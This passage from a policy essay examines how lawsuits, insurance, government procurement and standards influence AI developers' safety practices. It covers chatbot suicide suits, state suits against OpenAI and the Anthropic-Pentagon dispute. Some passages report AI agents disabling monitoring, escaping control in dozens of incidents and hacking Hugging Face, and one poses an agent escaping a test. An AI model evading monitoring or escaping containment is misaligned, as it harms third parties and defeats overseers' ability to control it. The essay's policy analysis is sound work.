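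Even when the chatbot involved is known, the user's own decisions complicate a claim against its developer. A woman sued OpenAI over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company answered that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack.

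#### Modified open-weight models

If a user removes the safeguards from an open-weight model, its developer can also argue in its defence that somebody else made the model dangerous. A victim could answer that the change was foreseeable, because removing safeguards is known to be cheap. If the court blames only the user, the victim may get nothing, because few criminals could pay for the damage from a large disaster. If the court blames the developer, adding better safeguards may not reduce the developer's liability much, because users can remove those too. The developer might instead filter dangerous material out of the training data or keep its strongest models closed.

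### What liability did in other industries

#### Anaesthesia

In the early 1980s, anaesthesia was among the riskiest specialties to insure. At Harvard's teaching hospitals, anaesthetists made up about 3% of the doctors covered by the hospitals' own malpractice insurer but accounted for about 12% of its payouts. Many of the worst accidents happened because nobody noticed in time that a patient had stopped getting oxygen.

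A Harvard committee wrote minimum standards, which the hospitals adopted in 1985 and published in August 1986. An anaesthetist had to stay in the room throughout, check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and use devices such as an alarm that sounded if the breathing tube came loose. The American Society of Anesthesiologists approved similar national standards that October. Insurers also rewarded newer equipment. One Massachusetts insurer took 20% off the premium if an anaesthetist used both a pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen through a clip on the finger, and a monitor for exhaled carbon dioxide.

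John Eichhorn, who had led the Harvard committee, reviewed about a million operations on relatively healthy patients. Anaesthesia caused 10 severe accidents in the 757,000 operations before the standards and one in the 244,000 afterwards, which is less than a third of the earlier rate. But with so few accidents, the drop could be luck. Even if the risk had not changed, there was about a 21% chance that at most one of the 11 accidents would fall in the later period.

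Other evidence on the equipment is mixed. A Danish trial in the early 1990s randomly assigned 20,802 patients to surgery with or without a pulse oximeter. Staff with the device spotted far more episodes of low oxygen, but the two groups had similar rates of complications and death after surgery. The trial was too small to rule out that the device prevents very rare disasters.

Liability therefore seems to have helped a set of precautions spread quickly, although their exact effect on deaths is uncertain. Doctors also had other reasons to act, including a 1982 television programme about anaesthesia deaths. Insurers were well placed because they had many claims to learn from and could easily check whether an operating theatre had the equipment. By 2005 American anaesthetists paid less for malpractice insurance, after inflation, than they had 20 years earlier.

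#### Research and invention

Anaesthetists mostly adopted devices that already existed. W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore studied whether liability also encourages companies to invent. In a 1993 paper, they compared large American manufacturers in the early 1980s, using insurance data to estimate the companies' liability costs. They estimated that average liability costs raised research spending, relative to sales, by 15%, but that very high costs lowered it. The study was not an experiment, so other differences between the companies may explain part of the result.

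A 2017 paper by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo used a better natural experiment, comparing American states that had limited what patients could win for pain and suffering with states that had not. Patenting of medical devices fell by about 14% in states that introduced limits, and it fell most in fields where patients sued most. Doctors with less to fear from lawsuits presumably wanted fewer devices that made their work safer.

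In that study, the users of the devices risked being sued, not the makers. A hospital or law firm that is liable for its chatbot's mistakes may similarly demand a more reliable model, so some liability could influence developers through their customers.

In another study, Galasso and Luo examined the effect of newspaper reports in late 2009 that hospitals had given patients far too much radiation during CT scans. Patents and new products for radiation scanners then increased relative to other medical devices, especially patents and products that reduced the dose. Lawsuits and bad publicity came at the same time, so the study doesn't show how much of the increase was due to liability and how much to worried customers.

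#### Where liability slowed innovation

Galasso and Luo also found a case in which liability clearly did damage. A small company called Vitek made Teflon-coated jaw implants, many of which failed. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won almost all the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars on them, then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Other suppliers also withdrew. Patenting of implants fell by about a third compared with other medical devices, although patenting of the materials did not noticeably change.

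Suppliers left the medical implant market because it brought them very little revenue and very large legal bills. A company that gives away a safety tool for AI models might stop offering it for the same reason if victims could sue the company whenever the tool failed.

Small aircraft are a more disputed example. American manufacturers shipped nearly 18,000 in 1978 but fewer than 1,000 in 1994. They blamed lawsuits, although a recession and a large stock of used planes also hurt sales. In 1994 Congress barred most suits against manufacturers over aircraft more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that planes had fewer accidents once they passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer. Liability can make potential victims less careful, which matters more when those victims are businesses running AI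 agents than when they are bystanders.

### Lawsuits against AI developers

#### Deaths and self-harm

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. That day the company announced new safety features, including a message that directs users to a suicide prevention line. In December it introduced a separate model for teenagers. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed and treated the app as a product for some claims. That November Character.AI stopped allowing under-18s to have open-ended chats, citing questions from regulators and the press. In January 2026 it agreed to settle with Garcia and other families.

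In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. A week later the company announced parental controls for ChatGPT, and it launched them by the end of September. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had also met OpenAI's leaders. Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that the meeting and the company's actions after the lawsuit encouraged him.

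Many more families have sued since then. A California court combined the handling of 12 cases in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced further negligence suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Another suit, described in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, alleges that ChatGPT designed a schedule for a woman to reduce the medication that controlled her seizures.

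The courts have not yet decided whether OpenAI is liable for these deaths, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026), published on 1 December. But The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI could not stop one family's suit over a man who killed his mother and himself. A developer may change its product long before a verdict to avoid legal fees, bad publicity and further claims.

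#### Suits by states

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and eight others followed on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, they mainly accuse the company of claiming that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. Iowa added a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. Some of the states' demands go well beyond chatbots, such as limits on developing self-improving models unless someone can show that the models are aligned with human values (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026).

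California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about its practices. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to declare OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, order changes and take any profits from the practices.

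The state is also seeking $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation of its unfair competition law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents. If a court counted 80 violations, the penalty would be only $400,000. But courts can count differently, and California won $302 million from Johnson & Johnson over pelvic implants by counting the company's misleading communications separately. A court order that changed how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than a penalty of either size.

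According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" has faced. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, this would be a weak defence to a negligence claim if a cheap precaution was available. But California has made different claims, and a problem that all developers share may be one that nobody yet knows how to solve.

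Deception claims may not lead developers to adopt safety methods, because a developer can avoid such claims by making fewer promises as well as by keeping the ones it makes. The eight states, for example, allege that OpenAI created a false appearance of safety, and cite its unfulfilled promise to spend more of its computing power on safety research.

#### Did developers change anything?

| Legal action | What the developer changed | Link to the lawsuit |
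|---|---|---|
| Garcia's suit, October 2024 | Suicide-prevention messages, then a model for teenagers | Strong on timing |
| Raine's suit, August 2025 | Parental controls within about five weeks | Strong on timing, but officials were pressing too |
| Florida's suit, June 2026, and dozens of private suits | ChatGPT for Teens, August 2026 | Plausible |
| Eight states' suits, October 2026 | No clear change so far | None |
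| California's suit, November 2026 | No clear change so far | None |

Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) dates ChatGPT for Teens to August, so the October lawsuits cannot have caused it. Similarly, OpenAI had announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and extra monitoring by 26 August, before Bonta opened his investigation. The attack itself better explains these measures, although OpenAI's lawyers may well have expected a lawsuit.

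In the clearest cases of change, such as Replit's response to the deleted database, a known victim blamed a particular product and the developer quickly adopted a precaution that other industries already used. There is much less evidence that lawsuits have led developers to adopt difficult alignment methods or prepare for disasters that have not happened yet.

### Statutes and bills

California lawmakers have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. One law, in force since January 2026, stops a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Another requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide, and lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

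The European Union has gone further and explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product under its strict liability rules. Its revised directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must normally prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but a court can presume either if the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It also compensates only individuals, so it would not help a company in Hugging Face's position. In 2025, the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability.

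Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 show that lawmakers disagree widely about AI liability. The AI LEAD Act would create a federal right to sue over defective AI systems. The RISE Act would reward developers for publishing details of how their models work and what their limits are, by protecting them from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products.

It is too early to credit any of these laws with a particular change in a developer's safety methods, and the chatbot law took effect after OpenAI and Character.AI had responded to lawsuits.

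### What insurers exclude and require

Insurers could encourage AI developers to adopt safety methods, as they did with anaesthetists, but so far many have tried to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions that let insurers remove generative AI claims from ordinary business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion covering almost any use of AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large insurers had asked regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, though AIG, one of them, said it had no plans to use them.

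Specialist companies have begun to sell the missing insurance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with a set of requirements and regular tests. To get cover, a business must show that its agent resists common attacks and does not leak data. Most buyers sell or use AI agents, and no leading developer is known to have changed its training methods to satisfy an insurer.

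Those developers can buy only limited insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of coverage for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the amount was lower. A policy of that size could pay for many individual lawsuits but would cover only 0.3% of a $100 billion disaster.

### Proposals to strengthen liability

#### Damages for near-misses

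Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts make developers pay for catastrophes in advance, because no court can collect damages after a disaster that bankrupts the developer or destroys the legal system. If a smaller accident showed that such a disaster was possible, a court could add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk.

For example, an AI agent might escape from a test and do $5 million of damage. If experts thought the incident had a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a $100 billion catastrophe, the expected loss would be $100 million. The developer would pay $105 million instead of $5 million. It would then have a reason to prevent such a catastrophe even if it could never pay for the damage.

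Weil's proposal depends on an estimated probability, and no one has enough data to tell whether the figure in the example or one in 10,000 is right. At one in 10,000, the extra damages should be $10 million. American courts also usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages. The US Supreme Court has suggested that such awards should rarely reach ten times the actual damages, but the award in the example would be 20 times. The proposal would therefore probably require new laws or a considerable change in how judges apply the old ones.

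#### Compulsory insurance

Another proposal is to make developers buy insurance before they train or release a powerful model. In the earlier example, a developer with almost no assets had no reason to spend $2 million on the method. If it had to insure the full $100 million, a fair premium would be $5 million without the method and $1 million with it, so adopting the method would save $4 million in premiums, more than it cost.

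Requiring developers to carry liability insurance encourages them to adopt a safety method only if the insurer can tell whether they use it. Otherwise the premium is the same either way and the incentive disappears. Shavell reaches the same conclusion in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, and adds that the requirement may keep companies with few assets out of an activity even when their participation would be worthwhile. An insurer could easily check that a developer runs a classifier, but judging whether its alignment training has worked would be much harder.

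The insurance scheme for American nuclear power stations is one model for covering losses too big for a single insurer. Each operator must have $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the reactors contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. AI developers in such a pool would pay for each other's accidents, so they would have a financial reason to share safety methods and to press careless members to use them. But the nuclear scheme also limits the industry's total liability, so the public could be left to bear losses above that limit.

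#### Would developers hide what they know?

The strongest objection to these proposals is that companies may be penalized for being honest about risks. If a company writes down that a model behaved dangerously, a victim's lawyer can later use the document to show that the company knew about the danger. The company may therefore investigate less, record less and share less with its rivals.

The recent lawsuits give this argument some support. California's complaint cites OpenAI's own report that agents had disabled monitoring, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. The eight states cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack. Other developers will notice that published findings were used in lawsuits.

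Secrecy has legal risks too. Bonta also complains that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents it admitted to investigators. A company's opponents in court can usually demand its internal records, and missing ones make a bad impression. Under the EU's new directive, a court can presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to.

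Experience in medicine suggests that organizations can be open about harm even when they could be sued for it. Starting in 1985, the American Society of Anesthesiologists persuaded insurers to open their files on closed malpractice cases. Reviewers examined 1,097 cases and judged that better monitoring could have prevented nearly a third of the injuries, which strengthened the case for new monitoring equipment. In 2001, the University of Michigan's hospitals began to tell patients about errors and offer compensation. New claims later fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, although malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan.

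Weil's proposal would give developers more reason to hide evidence, because an internal record of earlier failures could raise the court's estimate of the risk and multiply the damages. The incident itself would be harder to hide when there is an outside victim. For example, Hugging Face knew that someone had broken into its systems, regardless of what OpenAI recorded.

Lawmakers can protect some safety records while still letting injured people sue using other evidence. American courts cannot admit the National Transportation Safety Board's official accident reports as evidence in a damages suit, and federal law protects certain error reports that hospitals share with safety organisations. A similar rule for AI could cover findings that developers share with each other about failures that injured nobody, while keeping ordinary business records available as evidence. Under a related rule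 that courts already apply, plaintiffs generally cannot use a company's later safety improvements to prove that it was negligent before.

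## Can large buyers make developers adopt safety methods?

A large customer can reward a developer for using a safety method before anyone gets hurt, whereas courts usually act after the harm. In the earlier example of four developers, each would lose $6 million by adopting the method alone. A customer whose business added that much profit could offset the loss.

### How a purchase can spread a technique

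The buyer can make the technique a condition of the sale. If the developer earns 25 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, it would accept that condition only for a contract worth more than $24 million.

A large buyer achieves little if it cannot check compliance. It can test whether a filter blocks harmful requests, but it can't easily see how carefully the developer protects its model weights. The developer may also make a separate version for that buyer and leave everyone else with the old one. This is easy with a filter that runs alongside the model, but expensive with a technique used during pre-training, because a second version would need a second training run.

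A guaranteed order from a large buyer can cover the fixed cost of adopting a safety method. Suppose a safeguard costs $6 million to build and $1 per user per year to run, and the developer doubts that enough customers want it. If a government agrees to pay $31 each for 200,000 staff for a year, the order covers both costs. The developer can then profitably offer the safeguard to anyone who will pay more than $1 per year. At the same price, an order for 20,000 staff would cover only a tenth of the building cost. A guaranteed order does little for a technique whose main expense is running it, because that expense grows with each new customer.

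A large buyer's purchase can also influence other buyers. A small company cannot test a model thoroughly, but it can copy a government's requirements or buy a product that the government has already tried. This works only if the government publishes what it learned and the other buyers have similar needs.

### Airbags in government cars

In the early 1980s, American carmakers sold almost no cars with airbags. General Motors had offered them in the mid-1970s but stopped after selling about 10,000 cars with them. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys vehicles for federal agencies, then sought bids for 5,000 cars with driver airbags. General Motors opposed the idea, and only Ford bid.

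Ford delivered the cars, all 1985 Tempos. According to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, GSA later bought 1,500 more and the Department of Defense bought 300. The Los Angeles Times' *Government to Buy Cars Equipped With Air Bags* (1987) reported that GSA paid $12 million for its second batch, or $8,000 per car.

Americans bought about 11 million new cars in 1985, so the first order amounted to roughly one car in 2,200. General Motors could ignore a customer that small. But the order gave Ford a reason to put airbags into an ordinary family car, and it produced evidence of how reliably they worked. NHTSA counted 167 crashes in which airbags inflated in the government and police cars it was tracking. It knew of no airbag that had failed to inflate as designed, and of only two that had inflated without a crash.

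NHTSA also wanted other buyers to follow. Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded in *Status of Two Department of Transportation Air Bag Projects* (1984) that NHTSA had the authority to encourage fleet owners to order cars with airbags. Several insurance companies bought Tempos, and Ford began offering airbags to the public as an option. By July 1988 Chrysler was making them standard in six car lines, according to Automotive Fleet's *Chrysler Introduces Driver-Side Air Bags* (1988).

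Regulation probably did more than the government's order. In July 1984 the Transportation Secretary, Elizabeth Dole, required all new cars to have either driver's airbags or automatic seat belts by 1989 (Automotive Fleet, *An Estimated 15,000 Saved by Airbags in Last 20 Years*, 2004). Carmakers could have met that rule with belts alone, so it does not fully explain why they turned to airbags. The good record of the government's Tempos may have been part of the reason.

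### Green buildings in California

Better evidence that private buyers follow public ones comes from construction. Some Californian cities required LEED, a certification standard for environmentally friendly buildings, for their own new buildings but not for private ones. *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014) tested whether private builders used LEED more as a result.

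A city that adopts such a rule may already have residents and builders who care about the environment, so simply comparing cities with and without the rule would exaggerate its effect. Simcoe and Toffel matched these cities with similar ones that had no rule, and used further statistical methods to separate the rule's influence from that of local tastes. They concluded that the rules increased private use of LEED.

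The rules also led local suppliers to invest in green-building expertise, according to NBER's *Public Procurement and the Private Supply of Green Buildings*. An architect who learns the standard to design a city library can use that knowledge on an office block, so the city has in effect paid part of the private builder's fixed cost. Government AI contracts could similarly create a pool of specialist testers whom banks and hospitals could later hire. Buildings are an easier case, though, because an outside certifier can inspect them and owners can advertise the certificate to tenants.

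### Security checks for cloud services

Since 2011 the US government has run a programme called FedRAMP to check the security of the cloud services (computing and software used over the internet) that its agencies use. An independent assessor examines each service and an agency authorises it. Other agencies can then reuse the evidence instead of starting again.

Suppliers have less reason to meet a condition if the buyer's own staff ignore it. In a GAO survey of 24 agencies, authorisations rose from 390 in June 2017 to 926 in July 2019, but 15 of the agencies did not always follow the programme. One used 90 unauthorised services, and the other 14 used 157 between them. In a later review, nine agencies told GAO they were using unauthorised services.

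The cost of authorisation keeps some suppliers out of the federal market. Agencies and cloud companies gave GAO estimates from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, a range partly explained by their different ways of counting costs. At a profit margin of 25%, a company that spent $1 million on authorisation would need $4 million of federal sales to recover it. A large supplier can spread that cost over many agencies, but a start-up with one interested agency may give up.

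Authorisation was also slow. The board that reviewed services for government-wide use typically handled about three providers a quarter and aimed to finish each within six months, according to ITIF's *Reforming FedRAMP*. A company could instead seek authorisation from a single agency. In 2025 the government began a faster version, FedRAMP 20x, which replaces some of the paperwork with automated checks.

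FedRAMP's effect on other customers is less clear, because sellers can make a separate version for the government. Microsoft and Amazon both run separate clouds for the US government, so a business that rents space from either company may not get the protections a federal agency gets.

### What the US government requires from AI sellers

In April 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to buy and use AI. Contracts had to bar sellers from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission. Agencies also had to test "high-impact" systems, such as those that affect people's benefits or medical care, before using them. That July, an executive order aimed at what the administration called "woke AI" restricted agencies to language models that follow "unbiased AI principles".

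GSA added a standard clause to its own contracts on 19 October 2026. The clause applies when the government buys a chatbot, agent or similar product that handles government data. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, describe the main terms.

| Subject | What the seller must do or accept |
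|---|---|
| Accuracy | Make reasonable efforts to prioritise accuracy, and have the model admit uncertainty |
| Testing | Allow automated government tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Weaker safeguards | Report a material reduction within seven days |
| Violations | Report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours |
| Subcontractors | Vet them, and pass the duties on to those that handle government data |
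| Suspension | Let the government stop using the model at any time |

The duty to report weaker safeguards is the most useful of the table's terms for safety. A developer that loosens a filter would have to tell a customer that can immediately stop using the product. But the developer is the first to judge whether the change is material. The government's tests can show how the model answers, but not how the developer trained it. None of the terms requires tests for dangerous abilities or protection of model weights.

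Sellers helped shape the clause. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to AI contracts in general. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to a later draft, partly because it might have excluded open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause relaxes the rules on foreign control, but only for models whose developers publish their code and data as well as their weights.

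GSA also removed most references to "unbiased AI principles", but sellers must still document how they test for those principles if asked. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who said she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. A seller that cannot tell what a test measures may change whatever it thinks the current administration dislikes.

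#### California's factsheet

California relies more on disclosure. Its March 2024 guidelines require companies bidding for state contracts to say whether their product uses generative AI and to fill in a factsheet on matters such as training data, performance and bias. State staff assess the risks before they buy. A factsheet takes the seller little work, and other buyers could ask for the same one. But the state does not set a general minimum standard, so a seller with a weak safeguard can comply by describing it accurately.

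#### What business customers ask for

Business contracts mainly protect the customer. OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to train on business customers' data by default, offer reports from outside security auditors, and agree to defend customers against some copyright claims. But they usually limit their liability to what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. A company that pays $500,000 a year and loses $10 million through a developer's mistake might therefore recover only $500,000.

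Some sellers also use contracts to get their customers to use safeguards. In 2023 Microsoft promised to pay copyright damages for business users of its Copilot assistants, but only if they kept the built-in filters on. Insurers may ask a business for similar precautions. Neither kind of contract gives much help to bystanders, such as the victim of a fake intimate image, because nobody represents them in the negotiations.

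### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the U.S. Department of Defense showed what can happen when a buyer objects to a developer's safeguards. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

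The agreement was a small part of Anthropic's business. In February 2026 the company announced that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, and the agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 0.7% of that. This share excludes sales to other agencies and to defence contractors that build Claude into their own products.

#### The limits on use

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

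Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing laws did not anticipate. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or obtain Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel production for national defence. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

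Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even for unrelated work. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, a senior Pentagon official wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about draft contract language.

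| Question | The Pentagon's argument | Anthropic's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Who should decide how the military uses Claude? | Elected leaders and commanders, within the law | The military makes military decisions, but Claude is unsafe for two uses |
| Could Anthropic interfere with an operation? | It could secretly build its own moral views into a model beforehand | It cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it, and the Pentagon tests each new one |
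| Would the limits get in the way? | Officers might have to call Anthropic for an exception during an emergency | The limits were in place for two years without complaints about Claude's performance |
| Why did trust break down? | Anthropic questioned a military operation and attacked the department in the press | The government punished it for speaking publicly |

#### Two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The law in her case concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would do so. By then the government had conceded that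 Claude was no riskier than any other AI model with opaque inner workings. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, considered the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The court declined to suspend the designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the Secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The decision supports limits on the military's own use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of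 Anthropic* (2026). Those limits are much narrower than the ban on all commercial dealings that Hegseth first announced.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice the law requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in November. Lawfare's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* predicts that the court will probably grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

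#### When buyer and seller disagree about safety

A large buyer can use its contracts to remove safeguards as well as to demand them. Anthropic meant its limits to protect people who might be watched or killed by mistake, while the Pentagon worried about soldiers who might depend on a tool its supplier had restricted. Both concerns are about safety, but a buyer uses its contracts mainly to reduce the risks it cares about.

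At the May hearing, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Katsas said it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The judges treated this unpredictability as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic, but it also supports Anthropic's side, because it is a reason not to let Claude choose whom to kill.

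The disputed limits were weak safeguards because they existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them or see how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon also had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. If one developer refuses, the military may therefore use another developer's model for the same purposes.

Making a separate version for one buyer can keep that buyer's safety standards, whether stricter or looser, from affecting everyone else. For example, the Pentagon uses Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can step in when they detect harmful activity, while Claude Gov's monitoring system only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

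Anthropic kept its limits, but it told the court that the full set of bans could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than the $200 million agreement. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Other buyers had taken the government's decision as a signal, much as insurers did when they bought Tempos with airbags. Trade groups told the court that their members feared similar treatment, so another developer considering limits on how the government uses its models now has to weigh that risk.

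## Do standards and regulation spread safety methods?

A standard is a written rule about how to do something or how good the result must be. Companies follow some standards voluntarily, and governments make others compulsory. A standard can cover every developer at once, whereas a contract covers only what one customer buys and leaves the developer free to sell a less safe model to everyone else.

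### What a standard does

A standard can help a safety method spread in three ways. Companies can learn from it what works, so a small developer doesn't have to test every published method itself. It also makes developers' claims comparable. If two developers both say their filters are strong, a buyer learns little unless both ran the same test. Finally, a binding standard stops rivals from undercutting developers that adopt the method.

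In the earlier example, any of the four developers could gain an extra $6 million by quietly dropping a method they had all agreed to use. A binding standard removes that incentive if the expected penalty is more than $6 million. If inspectors catch one cheat in four, the fine has to be above $24 million.

### Naming a method or setting a result

A method standard requires a company to use a specific method, such as running a filter on every request. A result standard requires it to achieve a specific result, such as blocking 99% of the attacks in a test, and lets it choose how. Inspectors can easily check whether a company follows a method standard, but the standard may stay in force after the reasons for it no longer apply.

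Standards can spread a weak practice and keep it in use after experts have turned against it, as happened with password rules. In the early 2000s the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) encouraged organisations to require complicated passwords and regular changes. Many people responded by altering a character or two. In 2010 researchers studied old accounts at the University of North Carolina and found that, if they knew someone's previous password, they could work out the next one within seconds about 41% of the time. NIST advised against routine changes in 2017, but the security standard for businesses that handle card payments kept requiring a new password every 90 days and offered no alternative until 2022.

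An AI rule could go wrong in the same way. If a government had legally required developers to use Anthropic's first classifiers in 2025, they would have had to keep using them after a much cheaper design became available.

Result standards avoid this problem but need a good test. China's technical standard for public chatbots, for example, requires a chatbot to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. The second limit stops a developer from passing by making the chatbot refuse everything. A chatbot could still meet both limits and answer a forbidden question phrased in a new way. Testing for rare disasters is even harder, because confirming a very low failure rate takes so many tests.

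Many AI rules in the United States and Europe instead tell each developer to write and follow its own safety plan. Such a rule can accommodate new methods without being rewritten, but a developer with a weak plan may also comply.

### Two industries that policed themselves

#### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Chemical companies feared strict new laws. In the late 1980s their American trade association required its members to join a programme called Responsible Care. Members promised to follow six codes on matters such as pollution, transport and emergency planning.

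Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in a paper published in 2000. They followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996 and compared each plant's toxic emissions with the amount expected for its size and industry. Members improved no faster than other companies, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. Companies with worse records than others in their industry had been more likely to join. Members assessed their own compliance, and the association had not expelled anyone for breaking the codes.

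Two later papers by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, using data up to 2001, estimated that membership increased a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% but reduced accidents by about 69%. Accidents damage a company's own equipment and injure its staff, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Members may therefore have kept the promises that benefited them.

#### The nuclear operators' institute

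American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Its teams, which include engineers from other companies, visit each plant about every two years. They watch operators work and grade the plant from 1 to 5. Chief executives hear the grades at a private meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer uses them to help set premiums.

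In 1980 the average American reactor produced about 56% of the electricity it could have produced at full power. By the early 2000s the figure was about 90%, and emergency shutdowns had become much rarer. Nobody can tell how much of this was due to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every nuclear operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare, and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the Three Mile Island accident.

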